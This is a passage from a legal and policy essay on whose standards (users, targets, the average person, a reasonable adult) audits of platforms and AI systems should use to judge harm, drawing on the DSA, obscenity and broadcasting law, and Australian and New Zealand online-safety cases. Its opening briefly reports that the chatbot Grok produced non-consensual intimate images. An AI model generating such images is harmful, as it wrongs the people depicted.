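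The list does not refer to an average user, and many of the people harmed may not be users at all. Hacker and colleagues cite the intimate images that Grok, the chatbot on X, produced in large numbers without the consent of the people shown. A woman in such an image has been wronged whether or not she has an account, and an auditor who recruited raters only from X's users could leave her out.

Platforms must also consider regional and linguistic aspects, including risks specific to one member state. An EU-wide average can obscure even severe problems in a language few users post in. If 0.1 per cent of a platform's posts were in Maltese and a fifth of those were threats, those threats would add only 0.02 percentage points to the platform's overall rate of threats.

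Recital 90, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Recital DSA 90*, is the closest the Act comes to specifying whom platforms should consult. It says platforms should test their assumptions with "the groups most impacted by the risks and the measures ...". Where appropriate, they should involve representatives of their users and of groups that their services may affect, as well as independent experts and civil society organisations. The recital is part of the preamble, so it guides interpretation but does not impose a duty of its own.

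For example, a platform that assumes teenagers find a type of diet video harmless could test this by asking teenagers who have had eating disorders. The recital does not specify how many teenagers to ask or what to do if they disagree. A representative, such as the head of a patients' association, can explain why a video is dangerous, but the platform would need a sample of patients to rate it to learn what share of them find it dangerous.

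The phrase "and the measures they take" also covers people harmed by a platform's attempts to prevent harm. Suppose a platform deletes every comment that contains an anti-gay slur. This will help gay users who receive abuse, but gay users who use the word affectionately among friends will lose their comments. Both belong to the group most affected, and they may disagree about whether the platform should delete these comments.

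### How an Article 37 audit works

Under Article 37, each of these very large services must have an independent organisation audit it at least once a year. The platform chooses and hires the auditor but may not interfere with its methods. The platform first gives the auditor a description of its internal controls and the benchmarks it uses to measure its own compliance. The auditor then estimates the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion, chooses its procedures, collects evidence and issues a conclusion on each legal duty. Each conclusion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative, and a single negative one makes the overall opinion on the platform's legal duties negative.

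The European Commission requires auditors to reach these conclusions with a "reasonable level of assurance", which it defines as high but not absolute. For each duty, auditors must also set a materiality threshold, the point beyond which errors or departures from the rules would reasonably affect their conclusion. The threshold can be a number, such as a maximum share of wrong moderation decisions, or a description in words.

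The platform's own view of harm can influence the audit at this stage, because the auditor must base its criteria on information that includes the platform's benchmarks. A platform might, for example, count only explicit threats as harassment and remove 99 per cent of them. According to the European Commission, an auditor who finds a platform compliant by its own benchmarks but has remarks about them should conclude "positive with comments". A bolder auditor could still fail the platform under Article 34 by arguing that such a narrow definition does not identify the risk appropriately.

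Article 12 of the Delegated Regulation requires auditors to use representative samples and to justify the sample size and sampling method in their report. Where appropriate, they must consider the period under audit, changes to the service, the effects of personalisation, and concerns related to groups such as minors, vulnerable groups and minorities. The European Commission explains that the aim is to minimise the risk that the sample leads to a different conclusion from "the entire population of evidence". That population consists of posts, decisions and records, much as the population in Fogliato and colleagues' *ASSERT* consists of transcripts, so even a perfectly representative sample can be judged by an unrepresentative set of people.

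Article 13 turns part of recital 90 into an audit requirement. Auditors of a risk assessment must analyse "whether and how" the platform tested its assumptions with the groups most impacted by the specific risks, and how it took account of regional and linguistic aspects. A platform that consulted nobody does not fail automatically, but the auditor must address the omission. Article 14, which covers measures against the risks, has no similar requirement, so auditors have no express instruction to check whether the platform consulted people whose posts its filters wrongly delete, even though recital 90 includes them.

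### What platforms and auditors sampled

Sekwenz and colleagues examined 19 reports from the first round to compare how platforms and auditors used samples. They compared risk assessments for 15 services and could not identify the company's sampling method for 10 of them, including Facebook, Instagram and X.

They regard Snapchat as the best example. It draws a random sample of content every day to estimate how much breaks its terms or the law, with a margin of error of 5 percentage points. YouTube has human reviewers check samples of videos to estimate the share of violations that its systems missed, but did not disclose the sample size. Both companies measure violations of rules that they largely wrote. The results therefore show how much content the reviewers thought broke those rules, and do not count a user who feels humiliated by a permitted video.

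The audit firms used their own sampling methods. EY typically took 25 items when there were more than 250 to choose from, and checked each for a given attribute, such as whether it was "correct or incorrect" or "present or absent". If it found an exception, it tested at least 15 more. KPMG sampled at random and took more items where it saw more risk, while Deloitte sometimes relied on its auditors' judgment instead of statistics.

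A sample of 25 is a weak test for a fairly rare harm. If 5 per cent of a platform's decisions are wrong, a random sample of 25 has about a 28 per cent chance (0.95 to the power of 25) of containing no errors. Samples of this size make more sense for checking whether a routine procedure works at all. Deloitte, for example, checked whether the fashion retailer Zalando had replied to 16 notices within a 30-day limit. Any competent person can count the days, so it hardly matters who judges.

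Whose judgment the auditors use matters a great deal when the attribute they are testing is whether a moderator was "correct" to leave up a joke about disabled people. Sekwenz and colleagues complain that EY's reports do not explain what the attributes were or which risks they related to, so a reader cannot tell whether the auditors were checking dates or judging insults, or whose idea of an insult they applied.

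### Who labels the sample?

The Delegated Regulation has detailed provisions on which content to sample but none on who should label it, so the task falls to the auditor by default. The European Commission refers to compliance assessments that require "contextual interpretations by the auditing organisation", and repeatedly to the organisation's professional judgment. Auditors may consult third parties, and the audit report template has a section for their names and contributions, but the regulation also allows auditors to label everything themselves.

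Suppose an auditor samples 4,000 posts that a platform's moderators left online and sets the materiality threshold at 5 per cent harassment. The platform passes if the auditor's staff label 160 posts as harassment (4 per cent), but fails if a panel of women politicians, who receive much of this abuse, labels 280 (7 per cent). The margin of sampling error is less than one percentage point in both cases, so the sample is large enough to compare either rate with the threshold. Both results could meet a requirement for representative sampling, and the regulation has no rule for choosing between them.

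An auditor could look for such a rule in Article 12. Audit evidence includes interviews and tests, and any sample of "data or information" used as evidence must be representative. Raters' answers are information, so on this reading an auditor who uses a panel must show whom it represents and consider whether minors or minorities need a separate analysis. The argument is plausible, but it applies only once the auditor has decided to use a panel, and it does not settle whether the panel should represent users, residents or the people under attack.

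Sekwenz and colleagues propose a more orderly way to label content. Auditors would write a codebook for each risk, and at least two people would label every item independently. The auditors would then measure how much more often the labels agree than they would by chance, and a team of experts would settle disagreements. This seems right for illegal content, where the codebook can follow the statute and a lawyer's view should count for more than a layperson's. It is less convincing for humiliation or distress. Two coders from the same office, trained on the same codebook, may agree almost perfectly and still miss what the targets would notice. The proposal partly allows for this, since auditors would also test risks with the most affected groups and explain how they chose those groups.

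*Click, Branch, Audit* (Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer toolkit for assessing risks to fundamental rights, which gives affected people's perceptions a more formal place. Under the toolkit, the severity of an interference depends partly on how the people concerned perceive it. Vulnerability is treated as a position that a platform can put someone in, rather than a permanent trait of certain groups. A gay politician, for example, may face little risk for most of the year but great risk during an election campaign. Auditors would have to set explicit materiality thresholds for each risk and, where relevant, for users in vulnerable positions, so that a low average could not hide a high rate among a few users.

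This would have changed the result in the harassment example if the auditor had set a separate threshold for abuse of women politicians and asked women politicians to label it. But asking people is expensive, and imagining their reactions is easy. Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues developed the toolkit in three workshops with 4, 11 and 20 experts, who tried it on two scenarios about fictional users. That is a sensible way to test a procedure, but an auditor who used the toolkit the same way would record experts' guesses about what affected people perceive.

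## Accepted standards of the audience in broadcasting and obscenity law

English obscenity law once judged publications by their effect on the people most easily corrupted. *R v Hicklin* (1868) concerned an anti-Catholic pamphlet, *The Confessional Unmasked*, which quoted sexual questions that priests supposedly asked women at confession. Chief Justice Cockburn asked whether it tended to "deprave and corrupt" people whose minds were open to immoral influences and who might get hold of it. Its distributor wanted to expose the Catholic Church, but the court held that a good motive was no excuse. American courts adopted the test, and some condemned whole books for isolated passages that might harm a susceptible reader.

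The European Commission's rule on chatbot notices also sets its standard by the people most easily misled, but under *Hicklin* such a standard kept the book from everyone else. In *Butler v. Michigan* (1957), the US Supreme Court struck down a state law against selling adults books that might corrupt the young. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that such a ban was "to burn the house to roast the pig".

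Later that year, in *Roth v. United States*, the Court rejected the susceptible reader as the standard. Juries now had to ask how "the average person, applying contemporary community standards" would see the dominant theme of the work as a whole. In *Pinkus v. United States* (1978), the Court held that when someone mails material to adults, the relevant community excludes children but includes sensitive adults, though the jury may not focus on them. An auditor who followed *Pinkus* would therefore let easily shocked adults serve on a panel but would not give them a veto.

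*Miller v. California* (1973) is still the leading American case. Marvin Miller had mailed brochures for sexually explicit books to people who had not asked for them, and a jury convicted him by the standards of California. The Supreme Court approved of using a state's standards instead of the nation's. Chief Justice Warren Burger thought it unrealistic to make people in Maine or Mississippi accept what Las Vegas or New York tolerates. Under *Miller*, a work is obscene only if it meets all three of these conditions:

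1. The average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient" (shameful or morbid) interest in sex.
2. It shows sexual conduct, of a kind that state law specifically defines, in a patently offensive way.
3. As a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

Community standards govern only the first two conditions. In *Pope v. Illinois* (1987), the Court held that the third depends on whether a reasonable person would find serious value in the work, because its value does not vary with how many local people accept it. An auditor could likewise assess offensiveness and value separately. Residents of a conservative town may be the right people to say how offensive they find a chatbot's explanation of contraception, but their answers would not show whether it has medical value.

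The US Supreme Court held in *Hamling v. United States* (1974) that jurors in obscenity cases may draw on their own knowledge of what the average person in their community thinks, so they do not need a survey to identify the community's standard. A jury is in effect a small panel of local raters who estimate other people's reactions. Raters in Wang and colleagues' study of AI images scored harm to themselves differently from harm to others, which gives some reason to doubt that jurors' estimates match what their neighbours would say if asked.

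### One national audience for radio, television and the internet

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, applies a national community standard. It restricts "indecent" material, a wider category than obscenity, between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. Material is indecent if it depicts or describes sexual or excretory organs or activities in terms that are patently offensive by contemporary community standards for the broadcast medium. In 2001 guidance, the FCC defined this standard as that of an average broadcast viewer or listener, rather than that of a particular locality or the person who complained.

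In a 2004 decision, the FCC said that it judges what the average viewer thinks by relying on its "collective experience and knowledge", gained from dealing with lawmakers, courts, broadcasters, public interest groups and ordinary citizens. It does not poll viewers. Most of the people it deals with have a professional interest or a grievance, so they are a poor sample of viewers. Broadcasters have also had trouble predicting the FCC's rulings. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside the agency's rulings on brief swearing and nudity because the agency had not given the networks fair notice that it would punish such material. The Court did not decide whether the indecency standard itself was constitutional.

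Local standards became harder to defend once a publisher could reach every state at no extra cost. The Child Online Protection Act of 1998 used community standards to define what commercial websites had to keep from minors. An appeals court blocked the law, reasoning that a website could not keep out readers from the strictest community, so that community's standards would bind the whole country.

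In *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2002), the Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that this problem alone did not make the Act unconstitutional, but the eight disagreed about why. Justice Clarence Thomas thought that publishers who wanted to avoid a strict community could use a medium that let them choose where their material went. Justices Sandra Day O'Connor and Stephen Breyer favoured a national standard for the internet. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for three justices, took the variation between communities seriously but wanted the lower court to first decide how much speech the Act covered. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, argued that community standards had originally protected speech but would now be used to suppress it. The Act never took effect, because courts later blocked it on other grounds.

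Lower courts have since split. *United States v. Kilbride* (2009) concerned two men who sent bulk emails containing sexual images. The federal appeals court for the western states tallied the justices' opinions in *Ashcroft* and concluded that juries must apply a national standard to obscenity on the internet. It still upheld the convictions because the law had been unclear at the time of trial. In *United States v. Little* (2010), the appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama refused to follow *Kilbride* and kept the local standard.

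Under a national standard, jurors are still local. O'Connor conceded that they would rely partly on their experience of their own communities, but she thought the remaining variation was acceptable. An auditor can do better than a court by recruiting raters from across the country instead of asking people in one city to imagine a national standard. Averaging those ratings can still hide differences between regions.

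### Generally accepted standards in British broadcasting

British broadcasting law also uses a national audience, but the regulator, Ofcom, commissions research on what that audience thinks. The Communications Act 2003 requires Ofcom to set rules that apply "generally accepted standards" to television and radio, to protect the public adequately from harmful and offensive material. Rule 2.1 of its Broadcasting Code repeats this duty. Rule 2.3 requires broadcasters to ensure that the context justifies material that may cause offence. Context includes the editorial content, the channel, the time of day, any warning, and the likely size, make-up and expectations of the audience. A swear word that is acceptable in a late-night drama can therefore breach the Code in a breakfast show.

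The research matters most directly under rule 1.14, which bans "the most offensive language" on television before the watershed and so requires someone to decide which words qualify. The watershed is 9 p.m., after which channels may show adult material. In *Ofcom explores latest attitudes to offensive language* (2016), reposted by WiredGov, Ofcom linked an earlier round of its research to its investigations and to generally accepted standards.

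The latest round, Ofcom's *Public attitudes towards offensive language on television, radio and video-on-demand* (2026), was based on an online survey of 4,289 UK adults. The polling company Ipsos ran it between 2 and 17 March 2026, using quotas to make the sample nationally representative. At least 1,000 people rated each of 183 words and phrases, or about 43 terms per person on average. They judged whether each term was acceptable on television before and after the watershed, thinking about the protection of children as well as their own experience of offensive content.

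Ipsos then held 24 online focus groups and 10 longer interviews between April and June. The participants included parents and people with a range of characteristics protected by equality law, such as race or disability. Ofcom turned the results into a report on how context changes people's answers and a quick reference guide, which for the first time rates each term separately for before and after the watershed.

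Of the official methods described so far, this comes closest to a declared reference rater population. The sample is large enough to measure UK adults' opinion of a word to within about three percentage points. It is much less reliable for measuring the opinion of the people a slur targets. Gypsies and Irish Travellers made up about 0.1 per cent of the population of England and Wales in the 2021 census, so a representative sample of 1,000 raters would include about one. The focus groups are too small to make up for this.

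Accepted standards also change. The 2016 research found viewers less tolerant of racist and discriminatory words than before, but more willing to accept swearing that reflected the real world. In New Zealand, the Broadcasting Standards Authority's *Language That May Offend In Broadcasting* (2026) reports a survey from late 2025 which found that tolerance of strong language had fallen since 2021, partly reversing a long rise. Auditors who rely on a population's ratings should therefore state when they collected them as well as from whom.

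### Regulators that tested their own rulings

The Broadcasting Standards Authority (BSA), which decides complaints about New Zealand radio and television, uses what it calls litmus tests to check whether the public agrees with its rulings on particular programmes. This is different from asking what people think of a word. Members of the public assess up to five BSA decisions on a chosen topic or standard. The BSA's *litmus testing 2017* (2017) describes four face-to-face focus groups meant to show whether its decisions reasonably reflected the public's current attitudes. The BSA now also uses a survey.

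The BSA's *Litmus testing 2026* (2026) covered five decisions on complaints about bias. The research company Verian questioned 582 adults online between 15 and 24 March 2026. Each person rated about three of the decisions on a five-point scale, and each decision was rated by 348 people. The BSA counts "acceptable", "good" and "very good" as agreement, and aims for at least 75 per cent of participants to choose one of these.

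On average, 86 per cent of respondents agreed with the BSA's decisions. The BSA reported 87 per cent agreement with its decision on a radio item about Māori and Pasifika people in the New Year Honours list, and 76 per cent with its decision on a television interview with the politician Christopher Luxon. The maximum margin of error for a single decision was 5.3 percentage points, so agreement with the Luxon decision could have been below the target in the wider population.

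These rates probably overstate how often the public would reach the same verdict unaided. Three of the five answers count as agreement, including "acceptable", which people can choose even if they would have decided otherwise. Participants also read the BSA's reasons. The BSA's *Litmus Testing 2024* (2024) covered programmes about gender identity and found an average of 91 per cent agreement. Most people accepted the reasoning even when they disagreed with the outcome. That is good evidence that the regulator explains its decisions well, but to find out whether it judges as the public does, researchers would have to collect people's verdicts on the programmes before showing them the ruling.

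In the 2021 test, on discrimination and denigration, an average of 78 per cent of participants agreed with the five decisions. Scoop's *BSA Research Reveals Different Attitudes To Discrimination And Denigration On TV/radio* reports that younger people were significantly more likely to agree when the BSA had upheld a complaint, and less likely when it had rejected one. If a regulator tests both kinds of decision, these differences can partly cancel out, so old and young people can have similar average agreement rates while wanting different rules.

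The tests may not continue, because the government introduced a bill to abolish the BSA on 22 September 2026, according to the New Zealand Government's *Legislation to disestablish BSA introduced* (2026). The media minister, Paul Goldsmith, argued that the BSA oversees only a small part of what audiences now watch and hear. He expected an industry body, the Media Council, to become the main regulator of journalism. Neville (2026) reported in *Government officials think scrapping the BSA is a really bad idea* that officials had warned him of "significant potential risks". The BSA keeps its role until the bill becomes law.

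Australia tried a more demanding comparison for films, whose age classifications are also a reference point in its online-safety law. Critics had long doubted that the members of the Classification Board were representative of the public. In December 1996 the government announced that panels of ordinary people would assess some of the Board's decisions before the films came out. The NSW Parliament's *Censorship in Australia* describes three panels of around 20 people of varying age and background, then three more in Perth, Adelaide and Bendigo, which reported in October 2000.

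The first three panels met in Sydney, Wagga Wagga and Brisbane. Panellists chose classifications themselves using the official guidelines, so their choices could be compared directly with the Board's. According to a library catalogue's summary of Keys Young's *Overview report of community assessment panels* (1998), they chose the same classification as the Board in six of nine cases. The summary calls this a high level of agreement, but nine cases are too few to conclude much. Even if they were a random sample, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 93 per cent.

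General surveys have produced more favourable results. In 2007, 77 per cent of Australian film consumers thought film classifications were about right, according to Australian Classification's *Efficacy of film and computer game classification categories and consumer advice* (2013). But people can be content with a system overall and still classify a third of its films differently. Results also depend on who is surveyed. In New Zealand, 69 per cent of the public thought the classification system was about right in 2011, and 8 per cent thought it was too strict. Among 16- to 18-year-olds in a 2013 report, 47 per cent thought it was about right and 40 per cent thought it was too strict.

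In *Researching community standards*, the Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC) called such panel studies useful but pointed out that they took the existing guidelines for granted. If the guidelines were stricter than the public wanted, the Board and a panel that both followed them could agree perfectly and still not reflect public standards. The ALRC therefore proposed a broader study of attitudes every five years, covering city and country, all states and the full range of cultural and linguistic groups. Australian Classification's *community standards and media content research with the general public* examined the guidelines themselves and found them largely in line with community standards.

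The ALRC also commissioned the *Pilot study into community attitudes to higher-level media content*, a small trial of a new method. Researchers compared the findings of two kinds of discussion forum and asked participants whether the discussion had changed their minds about banning or restricting material. An AI auditor also has to choose between using people's first reactions and using their views after hearing from others.

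### Why a majority may not settle the question

In *Adultshop.Com Ltd v Members of the Classification Review Board* (2007), the Federal Court of Australia had to decide what such surveys prove. The case concerned *Viva Erotica*, a film consisting entirely of real sex between consenting adults. The Classification Review Board had rated it X18+, the rating for films that show real sex "in a way that is likely to cause offence to a reasonable adult". Shops could therefore sell or hire it out only in the two mainland territories.

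The distributor argued that this meant a majority of Australian adults. One of its experts used the general population as the reference group, citing surveys in which 56 to 75 per cent of people thought that non-violent, sexually explicit material should be available to adults. Another used the audience, reasoning that people who watch such films are a sizeable group of reasonable adults and that the film was unlikely to offend them.

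Justice Jacobson rejected the majority test. He held that the law requires the Board to make a value judgment about the standards of a diverse community, not to work out whether 51 per cent of the public would take offence. Parliament wanted the Board's members to be broadly representative so that they could make this judgment. The Board could treat surveys as informative but could not base its decision on them alone. The Board also objected that the people surveyed had not seen *Viva Erotica* or a similar film. A person can also think that adults should be free to buy something and still be offended by it.

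Jacobson drew on a British case, *Director of Public Prosecutions v Collins* (2006), about a man who used racist terms in telephone calls to his member of Parliament. The House of Lords judged the calls by the standards of "an open and just multi-racial society", regardless of how the people who heard them had reacted. Accepted standards in this sense have a moral content that surveys cannot supply.

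The Supreme Court of Canada went further in *R v Labaye* (2005) and abandoned community tolerance as the test of criminal indecency. Jean-Paul Labaye ran a club in Montreal where members had group sex in a private apartment behind a locked door. Courts had previously asked what Canadians would tolerate other Canadians seeing or doing, even if they would not accept it for themselves. In *R v Butler* (1992), the Court had reasoned that the public would tolerate less as the risk of harm rose.

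Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin, writing for seven of the nine judges, gave several reasons for dropping the community tolerance test altogether. It is unclear who "the community" is in a diverse society whose members disagree. Even if a court could define it, most people have never considered the conduct in question, so there is little evidence of what they would tolerate. In practice, judges, jurors and expert witnesses tended to present their own views as the community's. The test could also allow members of unpopular minorities to be imprisoned for harmless conduct because the majority disapproved of it.

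Under the new test, the prosecution must prove two things. First, the conduct must by its nature cause, or create a significant risk of, harm to a value that the constitution or a similar fundamental law recognises. McLachlin gave three examples: confronting people with conduct that seriously interferes with their autonomy, predisposing others to antisocial acts, and injuring participants physically or psychologically. Second, the harm must be serious enough to be incompatible with the proper functioning of society. Labaye's club admitted only willing adults, and there was no evidence of any of these harms, so the Court acquitted him. The two dissenting judges objected that the majority had discarded social morality as a ground for criminal law and would have kept the tolerance test.

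McLachlin's criticism applies more to a regulator who imagines the community than to one who surveys it, since a survey can define its population and show people the material first. But a survey cannot answer her objection about minorities, because if the majority is prejudiced, an accurate survey will reflect that prejudice. An auditor who adopted the Canadian harm test would still need some raters, because whether a chatbot's sexual remark seriously interferes with someone's autonomy depends partly on how people in that position experience it. The raters would report specific effects, such as fear or pressure to leave a service, instead of general approval or disapproval.

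### Whose standard applies across EU borders

Each of these bodies works within one country. For programmes that cross borders inside the EU, the Audiovisual Media Services Directive, last substantially amended in 2018, avoids the need to identify a common European audience. Under its country-of-origin rule, a broadcaster or streaming service must follow the law of the member state with jurisdiction over it, usually the one where it has its head office and makes its editorial decisions. Other member states must let their residents receive the service and generally may not restrict it for breaking their own stricter rules on matters the directive covers.

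As an exception, Article 3 lets a receiving state temporarily restrict a service that manifestly, seriously and gravely breaks the directive's rules on incitement to hatred or the protection of minors. The service must have done so on at least two earlier occasions in the previous 12 months, and the state must first notify the provider, the country of origin and the European Commission. A state cannot intervene just because local tastes are stricter. Article 4 has a separate procedure against providers that settle in one state to escape the rules of the state their programmes are mainly aimed at.

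In *Mesopotamia Broadcast and Roj TV* (C-244/10 and C-245/10, 2011), the Court of Justice considered the limits of the rule. Roj TV broadcast in Kurdish from Denmark, where the broadcasting authority had found that its programmes did not incite hatred. Germany banned the company's activities because it considered that the programmes glorified armed struggle by the Kurdistan Workers' Party. The Court held that Germany could act against the company's activities on German soil under its general laws, provided that it did not prevent retransmission of the Danish broadcasts as such, so the Danish judgment prevailed for the broadcasts themselves.

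The country-of-origin rule determines which law applies and which regulator enforces it, but not whose judgment the regulator should seek. If a streaming service based in Ireland makes a comedy series for Polish viewers, Irish law applies, but an Irish regulator could still recruit Polish raters to explain how the jokes come across. The directive covers programmes and video-sharing platforms and would not normally apply to a chatbot. If an AI audit used the rule to select raters, a company could choose who judges its system through the location of its head office.

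## The ordinary reasonable person in online-safety laws

Broadcasting regulators mostly deal with programmes that may offend a whole audience, whereas online abuse usually has a target. What the nation would tolerate on television is a poor guide to how a threat or a cruel joke affects the person who receives it. Several online-safety laws therefore use an ordinary reasonable person as the standard, and some put that person in the target's position. Courts and regulators then have to decide how much of the target's situation the reasonable person shares and what that person knows about the sender.

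### Two tests in Australian law

Australia's *Online Safety Act 2021* allows the eSafety Commissioner, the national online-safety regulator, to order a platform to remove cyber-abuse material targeted at an Australian adult. The target must ordinarily live in Australia, but the person posting it can live anywhere.

Section 7 defines this material by using the ordinary reasonable person twice:

1. **Intent.** An ordinary reasonable person would conclude that the material was likely intended to cause serious harm to a particular Australian adult.
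2. **Offence.** Given all the circumstances, the material would seem menacing, harassing or offensive to an ordinary reasonable person "in the position of the Australian adult".

The ordinary reasonable person is an observer inferring someone else's purpose in the first test and a stand-in for the target reacting to the material in the second. Serious harm can be physical or psychological and includes serious distress, but ordinary fear, grief or anger is not enough. The regulator does not have to show that the target suffered serious harm.

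According to the government's explanatory memorandum, the test is how an ordinary reasonable person in the target's circumstances would regard the material. The regulator may consider whether someone singled out the target because of, for example, their cultural background, disability or experience of family violence. The regulator would therefore take into account that a woman is hiding from a violent husband, because fear is an ordinary reaction to that situation, but would not give extra protection to a man who finds any criticism unbearable.

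Under section 8, the regulator must also consider the standards of morality, decency and propriety that reasonable adults generally accept in deciding whether material is offensive. If most Australians saw nothing wrong with a joke that ordinary members of a minority found degrading, these standards would conflict with the target's perspective. Section 8 has no rule for choosing between the two.

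### What the reasonable person knew about Elston's post

Deputy President Damien O'Donovan of the Administrative Review Tribunal decided *X Corp. and Elston v eSafety Commissioner*, a case about a single post, in *Decision and Reasons for Decision* (2025). In February 2024, the *Daily Mail* ran a hostile article about Teddy Cook, an Australian transgender man whom the World Health Organization had appointed to a panel on transgender health. Chris Elston, a Canadian activist known as Billboard Chris, linked to the article on X, called Cook a woman, and wrote that people who belonged in psychiatric wards were writing guidelines for others who belonged there.

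Cook complained to the regulator, which first asked X to review the post informally. X found no breach of its rules. On 22 March 2024 the regulator issued a removal notice, and X blocked the post in Australia. Elston and X both asked the tribunal to review the notice.

The official who issued it had seen little more than the post, the article and the complaint. The tribunal held a five-day hearing with evidence from psychiatrists, social media researchers and Elston, so the parties argued about how much of that evidence the ordinary reasonable person could know.

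The regulator wanted to use the reader from defamation law, who skims an article and forms a general impression without analysing its words. This reader would know the post, the linked article and Elston's profile, and would understand roughly how X works and that public debate about gender is heated. Elston's later testimony about his motives would be irrelevant.

X wanted to include the immediate context at the time of the post, even if readers could not see it. The ordinary reasonable person could therefore know that Elston had never heard of Cook before reading the article. But they could not know how many likes the post later received, or consider Elston's statement that he bore Cook no ill will.

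Elston's lawyers argued that any relevant evidence should be included, whenever and however the regulator or tribunal obtained it. Under this approach, his testimony would count but would not be conclusive.

O'Donovan accepted Elston's account and rejected the defamation model for several reasons. Defamation law protects a person's reputation among the general public, so it makes sense to ask how a typical reader would understand an article. The publisher's intention is irrelevant in defamation law but central to section 7. Parliament also gave the regulator powers to demand documents and question people under oath, which would be of little use if the ordinary reasonable person had to ignore the results. It had added a right to internal review so that people who posted material could give their side. The defamation model could also exclude the complaint, which was the only evidence that Cook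 had seen the post.

X's lawyers illustrated why context matters with the message "I'll see you in Melbourne tonight, darling", which looks harmless unless the reader knows that the sender is a domestic abuser and the recipient is hiding in Melbourne. O'Donovan used this example against the regulator, but he also thought that once outside evidence was allowed, X had no firm basis for excluding some of it.

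The parties also disagreed about the word "likely". The regulator argued that a real chance of harmful intent was enough. O'Donovan required the ordinary reasonable person to find such intent more probable than not, partly because Parliament had wanted a higher threshold for adults than for children. If a panel of raters applied this test, the auditor would also have to decide how many of them must find harmful intent more probable than not.

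O'Donovan found that an ordinary reasonable person in Cook's position would regard the post as offensive. He reached this finding in one paragraph and cited no survey of transgender people. He also thought that the post, read in isolation, looked like an attempt to wound Cook, and that someone who knew nothing else might be entitled to infer that it was intended to cause serious harm.

O'Donovan reached the opposite conclusion from the wider evidence. Elston had not known of Cook before, and he referred to all transgender people by their sex at birth. He had tagged the WHO but not Cook, and had done nothing to bring the post to Cook's attention or start a mass attack. O'Donovan found that Elston was indifferent to Cook's distress, which fell short of intending it, and set the notice aside on 1 July 2025.

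The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) noted in a commentary that the ruling makes the "ordinary reasonable person" very well informed. O'Donovan's reasons for this are persuasive when the question is what somebody intended. They are weaker for the offence test, in which the ordinary reasonable person reacts to material as its target would, because the target had not read the regulator's file.

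An auditor who wants ratings of intent should therefore decide in advance what the raters will see. Half of a panel could read only the post while the other half read it with its background. The difference between their ratings would show how much the ratings depend on context, and Elston's case suggests it could be large.

The intent test is hard to apply to AI. If a user asks a chatbot for an insult and posts it, the regulator can consider the user's purpose. If the chatbot insults the user unprompted, there may be no human purpose for an observer to infer. An auditor could use the offence test alone, but O'Donovan warned that without the intent test, section 7 would be a broad "censorship tool based on emotional responses". The auditor would then need another limit, such as a minimum level of severity.

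eSafety's list of legal proceedings, last updated on 27 February 2026, shows no appeal in the Elston case, although it also omits the original case. The regulator did appeal in another dispute over a post on X, *eSafety Commissioner v Baumgarten* (2026), but the issue there was whether the tribunal had the power to hear the case, and the Federal Court of Australia dismissed the appeal. O'Donovan's reading of section 7 therefore appears to stand, though a tribunal's decision does not bind the courts.

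Senator Fatima Payman introduced the *Online Safety Amendment (Broadening Adult Cyber Abuse Protections) Bill 2026* (Parliament of Australia, 2026) in March 2026 to lower the threshold for adult cyber-abuse.

### The reasonable adult of film classification

Australia's Act applies a different test to "class 1" material, which the regulator can order platforms to remove without showing that it targets anyone. This is mainly content that the Classification Board has refused to classify or would probably refuse. Under the classification code, the Board refuses material that seriously offends against standards "generally accepted by reasonable adults". The regulator therefore has to predict how the Board's film classifiers would judge what reasonable adults accept.

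Delia Rickard's statutory review of the Act, which the government published in February 2025, criticised this reliance on a scheme built for films, publications and computer games. Rickard recommended that the Act define harmful online material in its own terms. The regulator, eSafety, had already avoided testing that reliance before a tribunal. It had ordered X to remove footage of a terrorist attack on a religious leader in Sydney, and X challenged the order. When they settled the case, eSafety said it was more appropriate to wait for the government's response to the review.

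Australia's Digital Duty of Care Act, a newer law, relies much less on imagined people. Parliament passed it on 25 November 2026, as Smalley (2026) reported in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*. The Act requires online services to assess and reduce risks before harm occurs. Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms* lists providers of AI chatbots among those the Act covers.

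The September draft of the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) defines seriously harmful material by a list of categories, such as death threats and encouragement of suicide. One category is material "intended to cause serious harm by menacing or harassing an individual", which keeps the intent requirement of section 7 but not its reference to the ordinary reasonable person. However, a company weighing up safety measures must consider how much privacy an ordinary reasonable person would expect.

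The list makes some decisions easier, since raters will rarely disagree about an explicit death threat. But the draft also lists material that promotes "hostile attitudes towards women or gender equality" as harmful to children, and people will disagree about that. Without the ordinary reasonable person as the test, the company or the regulator has to decide whose reading counts. That test will still apply to individual complaints, because the Australian Government planned to retain the existing removal schemes (*Digital duty of care for Australia*, 2026).

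### Imagined and actual victims

Under New Zealand's Harmful Digital Communications Act 2015, a court can convict someone of causing harm by posting a message only if it finds that the person intended to harm the victim, that the message would harm an ordinary reasonable person in the victim's position, and that it did harm the victim. Harm means serious emotional distress. The court can consider the victim's age and characteristics, how extreme the language was, whether the message was true and how widely it spread.

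The combination protects a defendant whose victim was unusually fragile or unusually tough. An auditor who applied it to a chatbot would need both a panel's judgment of the output and evidence of what happened to the user. Australia's removal scheme doesn't require actual harm, which suits a regulator that has to act quickly.

*Police v B* (2017) concerned a New Zealand man who had posted photographs of his estranged wife in her underwear. The trial judge was not satisfied that her reaction was serious emotional distress. The High Court overturned the decision and said that the assessment is partly a question of fact and partly a value judgment. Even when a real victim testifies, the court decides whether the distress was serious enough.

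Singapore's Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act, passed in November 2025, provides for a commission that can order the removal of harmful material at a victim's request. The test for online harassment is whether a reasonable person would think the material likely to cause the victim harassment, alarm, distress or humiliation. This reasonable person seems to be an observer who predicts the victim's reaction, much as the raters of AI images in Wang and colleagues' study guessed at harm to others.

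### From ordinary sensibilities to an appreciable number

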